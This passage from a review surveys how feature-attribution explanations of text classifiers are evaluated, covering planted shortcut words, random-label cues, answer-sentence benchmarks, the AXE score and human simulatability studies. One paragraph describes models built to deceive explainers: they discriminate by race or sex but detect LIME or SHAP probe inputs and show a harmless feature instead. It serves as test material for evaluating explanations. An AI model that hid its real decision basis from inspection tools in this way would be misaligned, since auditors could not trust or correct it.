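| LRP | 84–92 | 79–89 | 86–91 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94 | 78–89 | 85–91 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 61–84 | 60–82 | 85–91 |
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 61–70 | 25–79 | 19–63 |
| Random word | 66–70 | 19–22 | 27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66–67 |

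Random choice does well on Yelp because there are only two labels, and the predicted label usually matches most of the sentences. The newsgroup scores are more informative because there are 20 possible labels.

LIMSSE did best overall on the hybrid test. On the verb test, it did no better than always choosing the last word, because a six-word snippet often can't contain both the subject and the words next to the verb. Someone who had run only the hybrid test would have ranked LIMSSE first for both kinds of task. Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT for both, and LIMSSE only where short phrases decide the label.

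The answer key in these tests is only probably right. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good sign of a plural verb even though it is not the subject. Poerner and colleagues advise caution about the absolute scores but still trust the comparison between methods. That is reasonable as long as errors in the key lower every method's score by about the same amount, but a method that was unusually good at finding clues like "few" would lose more points than the others.

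### Planting a shortcut and confirming that the model uses it

More reliable ground truth requires control over what the model learns. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a few telltale words. Explanation methods can disagree too much to confirm this. For the same BERT model and the same sentence about a film, a gradient method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between.

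Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that an explanation method ought to find.
2. Copy some of the real training texts, insert invented words, and set the label according to the shortcut. Add these copies to the real data, which makes the dataset 20 percent larger. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
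4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Have each explanation method rank the words of the test texts.
6. Measure how near the top of each ranking the planted words are.

Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of shortcut, using invented words such as "#0" and "#1". In the simplest, "#0" alone makes the label negative and "#1" alone makes it positive. In the "token in context" shortcut, they do so only if a third invented word is also present. In the "ordered pair" shortcut, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

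The two-word shortcuts imitate a real problem. Classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, but "3" alone doesn't indicate whether a review is negative. Bastings and colleagues also put single words from the pairs into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, to keep the models from treating any invented word as a signal.

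The check in step 4 compares the two models on the texts with shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7 percent of them right. Models trained on the original data got 50 percent, which is chance, so nothing in these texts except the shortcut predicts the label. On ordinary texts, training on the mixed data lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

Two scores measure the rankings. For a shortcut of k words,

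precision = (number of planted words among the top k) / k,

averaged over all texts. The mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go to find all the planted words. If a method ranks the words of an ordered pair 1st and 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

### Which method found which shortcut

Bastings and colleagues used short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows precision in percent, averaged over the three datasets, for one version of each method. The LIME version made 3,000 altered copies of each text by replacing words with a marker for unknown words.

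| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (length) | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| BERT, LIME | 99 | 75 | 75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| LSTM, gradient (length) | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 | 78 | 77 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 100 | 60 | 87 |

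LIME finds single planted words almost perfectly in both models but misses about a quarter of the words in the pairs. The words it misses tend to be far down its list. For the word in context in full film reviews, LIME's precision with BERT was 77 percent, but its mean rank was 97, compared with 2 for the gradient. A developer who looked at just the top few words would often see only half of the shortcut.

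The best method for one network can be nearly useless for another. The plain gradient worked best for BERT but poorly for the LSTM, consistent with its poor scores on older networks in the 2018 study. Multiplying the gradient by the input (gradient × input) worked well for the LSTM but poorly for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy. Success with an easy cue also did not guarantee success with a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient × input found every planted word in the film reviews when the cue was a single word, but only 35 percent when the cue depended on context.

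Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for one word is a list of hundreds of numbers, which must be reduced to a single score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length gave the results in the table. Averaging the numbers, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, reduced the precision for BERT from nearly 100 percent to about 40 percent. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another team, which took the average, had found planted single words in SST-2 only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

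LIME's settings had a smaller but clear effect. For ordered pairs in full reviews, its precision with BERT rose from 44 to 70 percent when the number of altered copies increased from 100 to 1,000, but only to 71 percent with 3,000. Deleting words gave worse results on average than replacing them with a marker. These numbers come from a single training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be real.

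### Random labels that leave only the cue

In the shortcut experiments, the models could still use ordinary evidence on ordinary texts. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed that possibility in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They kept each original label with probability r, flipped it otherwise, and then added a cue that matched the resulting label. Without the cue, no model for a task with two labels can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the original evidence doesn't help predict the label, so a model that gets 97 percent right must be using the cue. The chance of guessing at least 60 percent of 1,000 such test examples correctly is less than one in a billion.

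In one test on text, researchers randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative. They then replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "the" in the reviews labelled positive, and with "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention reached more than 97 percent accuracy, which required using the articles because nothing else in the reviews predicted the label. Yet the articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3 percent. This is strong evidence against treating attention weights as an explanation of this network.

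Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select words and then classify the review from those words alone. Each model had to select a set share of the words, between 7 and 15 percent, and all but one picked out the articles almost as accurately as that share allowed. In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. The models then selected almost nothing but articles, but some missed useful ones and selected useless ones. A reader would have concluded that the useless articles affected the prediction, although the classifying part of the model could ignore them.

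They tested LIME only on images. They trained networks to tell similar birds apart, using random labels and a planted artefact such as a watermark or a blurred patch. LIME, SHAP and three gradient methods all failed to find the artefacts consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum as LIME does, did best. On average, 69 percent of its total score fell on the altered region when that region covered 40 percent of the image. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, co-authored the study.

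### Questions whose answer is in one sentence

A task can also supply its own ground truth. *QUACKIE* (2020), by Rychener, Renard and colleagues, has models decide whether a Wikipedia passage contains the answer to a question. If it does, the sentence with the answer should be the most important, and the dataset already records where that sentence is. The ground truth is the whole sentence because a model may recognise the answer from the words around it. In "The capital of France is Paris", "the capital of France is" may be a better sign that the question has an answer than "Paris".

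Rychener and colleagues checked this key on two models by deleting sentences. Deleting the answer sentence lowered the probability of "answerable" by an average of 0.70 in one model and 0.62 in the other. Deleting everything else lowered it by only 0.04 and 0.03. They conclude that the key is accurate.

That model's probabilities are nearly always 0 or 1, so the average fall of 0.62 means that it still predicted "answerable" in about 38 percent of the passages after the answer was removed. In those passages the answer sentence was enough for the prediction but not necessary, so a good explanation might reasonably have pointed elsewhere.

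The table shows how often, in percent, each method gave the answer sentence the highest total score. The passages averaged about five sentences.

| Method | Model trained to find answers | Model trained to say whether there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.1 | 74.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.9 | 66.7 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| LIME, 10 copies | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| SHAP, 100 copies | 65.9 | 54.9 |
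| Random | 25.4 | 24.6 |

Rychener and colleagues conclude that methods with access to a model's internals are considerably better than methods without it. But they ran LIME, which has no such access, with at most 100 altered copies of each text instead of the default 5,000, because they estimated that the default would take close to 200 days on one graphics processor. LIME improved greatly between 10 and 100 copies, and in the shortcut experiments it kept improving up to about 1,000. The comparison therefore shows that gradient-based methods are better when computing time is short, but not how LIME would perform at its default setting.

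They also report a signal-to-noise score. It squares the difference between the answer sentence's score and the average of the others, then divides by the variance of the others. Squaring removes the sign, so a method gets the same credit whether it ranks the answer sentence far above the rest or far below. On the second model, plain gradients scored 37.3 and random rankings 37.7, although the gradients picked the right sentence three times as often.

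### Models simple enough to supply the answer

Several teams followed the 2016 LIME paper in using models whose workings they could read. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME with anchors, a method that looks for a few words sufficient to fix the prediction. One of the models tested labels a review positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive weight, but the anchor is just "good", since that word is enough.

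Another model requires both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor contains both words. Add one more "very", and the word disappears from the anchor. The arithmetic explains why. To test whether "good" alone is sufficient, the method hides each of the other words with probability 1/2 and asks whether the prediction holds at least 95 percent of the time. It holds as long as one "very" survives, and the probability of that is

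1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.94 with four copies of the word, and

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.97 with five.

Lopardo and Garreau call this behaviour undesirable, and it would certainly mislead a reader who doesn't know the rule. But both anchors are correct by the method's definition of "sufficient".

They also used logistic regression models, in which a word's contribution is its weight times its TF-IDF value. They took as many of the model's top words as the anchor contained and scored each method's words against them by intersection over union. Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. LIME did better and was much faster on the long IMDB reviews, taking 0.73 seconds per explanation compared with 34 for anchors. The measure suits LIME because LIME fits a weighted sum to a model that is itself close to a weighted sum, while an anchor is not meant to list the most important words.

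*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), by Carmichael and Scheirer, tested explanations on models that add up separate functions of the inputs, so that each contribution is known exactly. The data were tables of numbers and small images, not text. Error was measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation's contributions are in the right proportions and 1 when they are unrelated to the true ones. On a model of Boston house prices, LIME's error was 0.709 and SHAP's was 0.001. On a neural network trained on criminal records, LIME's error was only 0.062. The test favored SHAP, because when a model adds up one function per input, the Shapley value of an input is exactly its contribution minus the average contribution. LIME had a similar advantage in its own tests in 2016. SHAP's errors also grew as the models had more inputs and more interactions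 between them.

Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, wrote an equation for approving loans, generated 54 cases from it, and trained two neural networks on them. They then compared LIME's explanations of the networks with results derived from the equation. Both networks got all 54 cases right, but they had trained on these cases and could have memorised them. The networks may therefore compute something other than the equation, so LIME's explanations could describe them accurately even while differing from the equation's results.

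### When the model uses the cue in an unexpected way

Even a carefully planted cue can give the wrong ground truth. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers had assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these images could recognise the label from either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could tell which it was using for a given picture.

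A model can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom. The model may use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. A correct explanation of a negative image would then highlight an empty strip at the top, which would count as an error if the ground truth included only the visible watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept every region that any version of the cue could have changed.

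The two-word shortcuts have a weakness of this kind, because every text in the shortcut test set contains both planted words. A model that relied only on "#0" or "#1", and not on the context word, would still classify every text correctly, and a faithful explanation of that model would have a precision of only 50 percent. The stray words in ordinary reviews make models less likely to learn this, but the accuracy check cannot rule it out. The LSTM's gradient scored almost exactly 50 percent on several of these tests. The gradient is probably at fault, since LIME and integrated gradients found more of the planted words in the same network. Testing the model on texts with only one of the two words would settle the question.

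### Artificial cues and real ones

An invented word that always decides the label is probably easier to find than most cues in real data. The results support this, since methods that found every word planted alone missed many of the planted pairs. Failure on an easy cue is therefore more informative than success, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtler cues if it can't find a word that alone decides the label. The beer reviews avoid part of the problem because their cue consists of ordinary words, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more natural cues.

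Bastings and colleagues also deliberately chose only cues that highlighting can show, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Their two kinds of network had about 5 million and 109 million weights and chose between two labels, so we can infer little from the results about much larger models that write whole answers.

Tests with planted cues cannot certify the explanations of a model already in use, because the cues that model relies on are unknown. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their framework can expose a poor method but cannot prove that a method is faithful to every model. Zhou and colleagues propose that, before analysing the real model, developers train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known cue and check whether their chosen method finds it. Because the best method differs between BERT and an LSTM,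 the trial model should be the same kind of network as the real one and use the kind of cue the developers are worried about.

### Scoring explanations without ground truth

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, want to evaluate explanations without an answer key. They object that benchmarks often use one key for too many predictions. For a linear model, benchmarks commonly treat its coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction, although an explanation of one case should depend on that case. Scores that compare only the order and sign of the features also fail to distinguish very different models. An explanation that ranks the first of two features higher gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

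They also object to scores based on altered inputs, because these favour LIME and SHAP, which produce their explanations by altering inputs. Their own score, AXE, uses only real data. To score the explanation of one prediction, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k cases in the dataset most similar in those features alone. It then checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict the model's output for the original case.

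Suppose a model's output depends only on whether feature X₁ is positive. If an explanation names X₁, the neighbours have similar values of X₁, so nearly all of them get the same output and the score is close to 1. If it names an unrelated feature X₂, the neighbours' outputs are mixed and the score is about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to deceive, which decide by race or sex. These models detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates and use a harmless feature for those, so the explanation names the harmless feature. In all ten set-ups, AXE scored explanations that named the true feature higher than those that named the harmless one. For one model of credit decisions, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68. A score based on changing the important features failed in three set-ups, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed in seven.

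This is a good result for AXE, but Rawal and colleagues could tell which explanations were correct only because they knew which feature the models used. They needed this ground truth to show that AXE works, even though the score can be used without it.

Their objection to fixed keys is also weaker against planted words. In the shortcut tests, each text has its own key, the words planted in it. The key is also specific to one model, since a model trained on the original data does not use those words.

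AXE can mislead when features are correlated, because it measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. If every review with the word "superb" also contained "masterpiece", an explanation that named either word would get the same score, even if the classifier ignored one of them. A planted cue can separate prediction from use, because the researcher decides which words appear together. Rawal and colleagues limited their work to tables with a fixed set of columns. Reviews differ in length and wording, so using AXE on text would first require deciding how to judge the similarity of two reviews from a handful of words, and whether word order should count.

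## Giving explanations to people and measuring what they can do with them

Tests with planted cues don't involve readers, so a method that finds every cue can still be useless to them. To find out whether people understand explanations, researchers measure the size of the explanations, ask readers to rate them, check whether readers grasp the information shown, or give readers a task that a good explanation should make easier.

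### Size and ratings

Size is the easiest property of an explanation to measure. It can be the number of highlighted words, the number of features in a weighted sum or the number of nodes in a decision tree. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) fitted decision trees to imitate two neural networks. The trees had between 325 and 565 nodes for a network that sorted scientific abstracts by subject, and more than 5,500 for one that judged Amazon reviews. A person might follow the path to a single prediction, but could not understand the whole model from a tree of 5,500 nodes.

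*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the outputs of simple models of house prices. People could do this for a linear model with two features but not for one with eight. However, when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants compared two explanations of similar quality, they tended to prefer the one with more highlighted passages, so smaller explanations are not always more convincing.

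Ratings are also quick to collect. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Ratings and success at a task can differ because readers rate an explanation without knowing what the model did. Suppose again that the classifier of film reviews relied only on the word "drama". An explanation that highlights "handsome" would probably get a higher rating than one that highlights "drama", but readers who believed the "handsome" explanation would wrongly expect the classifier to label "an ugly, tedious drama" negative. Ratings can also be high when a task is so easy that people would have succeeded without an explanation.

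### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Readers can misjudge an explanation even if they believe it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English reviews. Red shading supposedly marked how important each word was to a sentiment model, but the shades were random. The workers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. A statistical model then separated the effect of the shade from the effects of other word and sentence properties.

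The shade of a word's highlighting had by far the largest effect on its rating, so the workers mostly read the highlighting as intended. But for the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ones. Schuff and colleagues think longer words seemed more important because the coloured area behind them was larger, and that the workers' own views of which words should matter influenced their ratings. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because a full stop did not seem important.

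The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English-speaking workers and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while a word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German study. In two of the studies, ratings also changed as participants worked through the sentences. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effect of word length with Wikipedia texts and SHAP scores.

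A different display can remove some of these errors. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar chart, which gives long and short words the same space, the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the shades to offset the expected errors removed the change over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. These experiments show that people misread highlighting, but they do not measure whether the errors lead to worse decisions.

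### Three tasks for three purposes

An explanation can serve different purposes, and a method may be good for one and poor for another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore designed three tasks:

- To test whether explanations reveal a model's behaviour, they showed people a text that a good and a bad model had given the same label. Participants saw up to three highlighted passages per model and chose the more reasonable model.
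- To test whether explanations justify predictions, they showed only the highlighted passages from a text that the model had classified with a confidence above 90 percent. Participants guessed the label.
- To test whether explanations help with uncertain cases, they chose texts that the model had classified with a confidence below 70 percent. Participants saw the predicted label, the probabilities, and passages for and against the prediction, but not the text, and guessed the true label.

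A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if hesitant, while a wrong answer scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if hesitant. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. Each task used 100 Amazon reviews and 100 abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics, and the models had misclassified half of them. Three crowd workers from a pool of 367 answered each question about the reviews. The abstracts required subject knowledge, so one person from a group of 121 graduates and postgraduate students answered each of those questions.

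The nine methods included two that chose words or short phrases at random. LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT have appeared in earlier tests. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the phrases that most support a label, and the decision-tree method picks phrases that the imitation tree checks on its way to a prediction. The average scores were as follows, with reviews first and abstracts second:

| Method | Choose the better model | Guess the predicted label | Judge uncertain cases |
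|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
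| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

No method helped people much in choosing the better model. On the reviews, the best method did not score significantly higher than the random ones, and the three workers who answered each question agreed barely more than they would have by chance. The phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT did somewhat better on abstracts that both models had classified correctly, scoring 0.24 and 0.22. In LIME's own test in 2016, most people picked the better classifier, but they saw six posts, and the worse classifier relied on obviously irrelevant words. In this experiment, people saw one text at a time, and the worse model for reviews was simply undertrained.

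LIME was best for justifying predictions. It scored 0.64 even on misclassified texts, so the words it highlighted usually led people to the model's wrong label. Those words can help a developer understand a known mistake, but they could also persuade someone who does not know that the label is wrong. Plausible explanations also score better on this task, so a method would score badly if it correctly highlighted a header word, such as "Posting", that the model had relied on.

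Most scores for uncertain cases are near zero because people tended to accept the model's label, which was wrong half the time. Even when shown random words, they scored 0.53 on reviews that the model had classified correctly and −0.43 on the others. LRP with phrases did best on the abstracts. For example, when the model labelled a computer science abstract as physics, LRP selected "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. A participant recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently chose the right label. The explanation helped because it justified the prediction so poorly. In practice, though, a person asked to check an uncertain case could usually read the whole text.

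### Do better deletion scores mean more useful explanations?

Human studies are slow, so it would be convenient if deletion scores predicted their results. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) compared the two for a small neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as about Christianity or atheism.

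Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the network's output, knowing that the network could be wrong. Five workers judged each explanation and were paid 3 cents per answer. The reviews had 445 workers and the posts had 406. For the deletion score, Nguyen removed the ten highest-ranked words one after another and averaged the drops in probability, which is similar to ERASER's average comprehensiveness.

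| Method | Reviews: fall in probability | Reviews: correct guesses | Posts: fall in probability | Posts: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

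On average, the deletion score separates useless explanations from useful ones. It does not help much in choosing among the better methods, whose scores are almost the same.

Nguyen also measured the Spearman correlation between each explanation's deletion score and the share of workers who guessed correctly. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On reviews that the network had classified correctly, it was 0.16 for positive predictions and 0.15 for negative ones. On misclassified reviews, the correlations were higher, at 0.29 and 0.37, probably because workers could not just rely on their own reading of the text. On the posts, they ranged from −0.16 to 0.34.

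A second deletion score, the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, gave similar results. A lower share is better, so the correlations should be negative. They ranged from −0.08 to −0.28 on reviews and from −0.20 to +0.13 on posts.

Most of these correlations are weak, and some have the wrong sign, although Nguyen calls them moderate. With five workers per explanation, one careless answer changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and such noise weakens correlations. Still, the results give little reason to trust a deletion score to predict how useful a particular explanation will be.

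Another experiment shows more directly that accurate highlighting helps people. Nguyen took the ten words highlighted using the gradient and replaced two, four, six or eight of them with random words from the text. With eight replaced, the share of correct guesses on film reviews fell from about 86 to 65 percent.

Some explanations scored well on deletion but still misled the workers. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with good reviews, but most workers who saw these names highlighted did not realise they counted in a film's favour. In another case, the network labelled a post from the atheism group as Christian with high confidence because of words such as "thanks" and "question", which were more common in the Christian group. The workers read the post and guessed atheism, because they saw the right words but did not know which label each one supported. Showing 20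 words instead of 10 did not solve the problem. With the three best methods, accuracy fell by about one to three points on reviews and rose by two to four on posts.

### Predicting the model without being given the answer

The workers in Nguyen's study saw an explanation of the output they had to guess. If the highlighted words are "terrific" and "brilliant", anyone can guess that the label is positive without learning how the model treats other reviews. Hase and Bansal designed their tests to prevent explanations from giving away the answer. They measured in two ways simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs.

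In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then put them away and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The score is the change in accuracy.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They then made the prediction again with an explanation of the original output. One review read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and its altered version read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model labelled the original positive and the altered version negative.

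Four controls make these tests stricter than earlier ones:

- The explanations never concern the inputs whose outputs participants have to predict.
- Participants also make predictions without explanations, so there is a score to compare with.
- The model is right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true label gives only 50 percent. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations change the model's output.
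- Participants have to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs would have an advantage.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME and anchors with three other methods. The models being explained were neural networks that judged short film reviews or predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that ends with the model giving a different label. The prototype method shows the most similar example from a stored set, along with the words that make it similar. The composite method combines the other four methods.

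The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95 percent margin of error. The last two columns group the same answers by test instead of by type of data.

| Method | Text | Tables | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
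| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

No method clearly helped people predict the text model. Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on tables and the prototype method's on altered inputs, are statistically significant. On average, chance alone would produce one such result in 20, so neither is strong evidence. The prototype method is itself a classifier, so its explanations describe a different model from the one LIME explained.

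The wide margins also mean the study does not prove the explanations useless. LIME's true effect on text could be a gain of 10 points or a loss of 9. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests, only about four for each combination of method and data. No group repeated the test without explanations, so part of any gain could come from practice. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so the forward test partly measures memory.

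The altered review about the "bittersweet" film shows how an explanation can fail to help. The anchor for the original label was the single word "bittersweet". From this, participants could tell what the model would probably do if the word stayed, but not if "teary" replaced it. LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights, so nothing suggested that changing three of them would flip the label. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this review.

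Participants' ratings did not predict their success either. On text, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The composite was among the best-rated methods for both text and tables but did not clearly improve accuracy on either. For individual text explanations, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For tables, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. A small link is possible, but ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people can do with an explanation.

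### Editing a text to change the label

If predicting outputs is too hard for people who have seen only a few examples, a prediction test may miss what they have learned. Someone might know that the word "family" counts against a text in a model's prediction without being able to tell how much it matters relative to 100 other words. Arora and colleagues therefore added a task in which people edit a text to lower the model's confidence in its label.

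The models in the study detected fake hotel reviews, a task people get right only about 60 percent of the time. This makes it harder for participants to substitute their own judgement for the model's. One model was a logistic regression with 88 percent accuracy, and the other was BERT, with 90 percent. For each review, a participant guessed the model's label and then had three minutes to edit the text without changing the writer's opinion of the hotel. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but couldn't add a complaint about the staff. The model's label and confidence updated on screen as they typed.

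Each participant practised on 20 reviews with explanations and took a test on 10 without them. A test review followed every two practice reviews, so that participants had less to remember than in the forward test. The results for BERT were:

| Explanation during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Labels flipped in practice | Labels flipped in the test | Fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
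| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlighting from a linear surrogate | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, with a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

As in Hase and Bansal's study, no explanation clearly helped people guess the label, but results on the editing task differed between methods. The most useful explanation came from a linear surrogate that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It gave the same label as BERT on 88 percent of those reviews. Participants saw its weights as highlighting, along with the 20 words that counted most for each label. In the test, these participants flipped the label more than twice as often as people who had practised without explanations. With the surrogate's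 highlighting alone, the improvement was smaller and not significant at the 5 percent level.

Integrated gradients helped only while participants could see them, and LIME did not help at all. Participants did use LIME's explanations, as 67 percent of their first word replacements in a review fell on the top 20 percent of words in LIME's ranking, but such edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by the other methods.

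The test favours global explanations, since a list of words that matter in general is useful for any new review. LIME's explanations are local, each covering a single review, and participants did not have them during the test. The results therefore support giving people a global explanation if they need to anticipate a model's behaviour, but they do not show that LIME's explanations were wrong. LIME's failure to help during practice is stronger evidence against it, because participants then had an explanation of the review they were editing.

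For the logistic regression, highlighting words based on the model's actual weights increased the average drop in its confidence during the test from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues' text describes this effect as significant at the 5 percent level, but their table of estimated effects marks it as significant only at the 10 percent level. People guessed this model's labels correctly 54.5 percent of the time with its weights and 53.1 percent without, so even a completely accurate explanation of a simple model did not make its outputs predictable.

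The study took each of its 173 crowd workers 90 minutes and cost about $4,000. Many researchers use much smaller samples. The predictions in *InterroLang* (2023), for example, came from six people, including four of the paper's authors. Language models are a cheaper substitute for human participants, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the models mostly solve the classification task themselves and change few answers when given explanations.

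Crowd workers have no stake in the model's decisions, so larger samples of them would not solve every problem. A hotel manager who suspects fake reviews might study an explanation more carefully, or already know what such reviews look like. None of these experiments were application-grounded, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for tests on people who use a classifier in their own work.

### Prose explanations and reasoning from language models

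More recent studies have tested whether people can use the explanations language models give for their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers and explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Participants saw the model's answer to a yes/no question that requires some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then predicted its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

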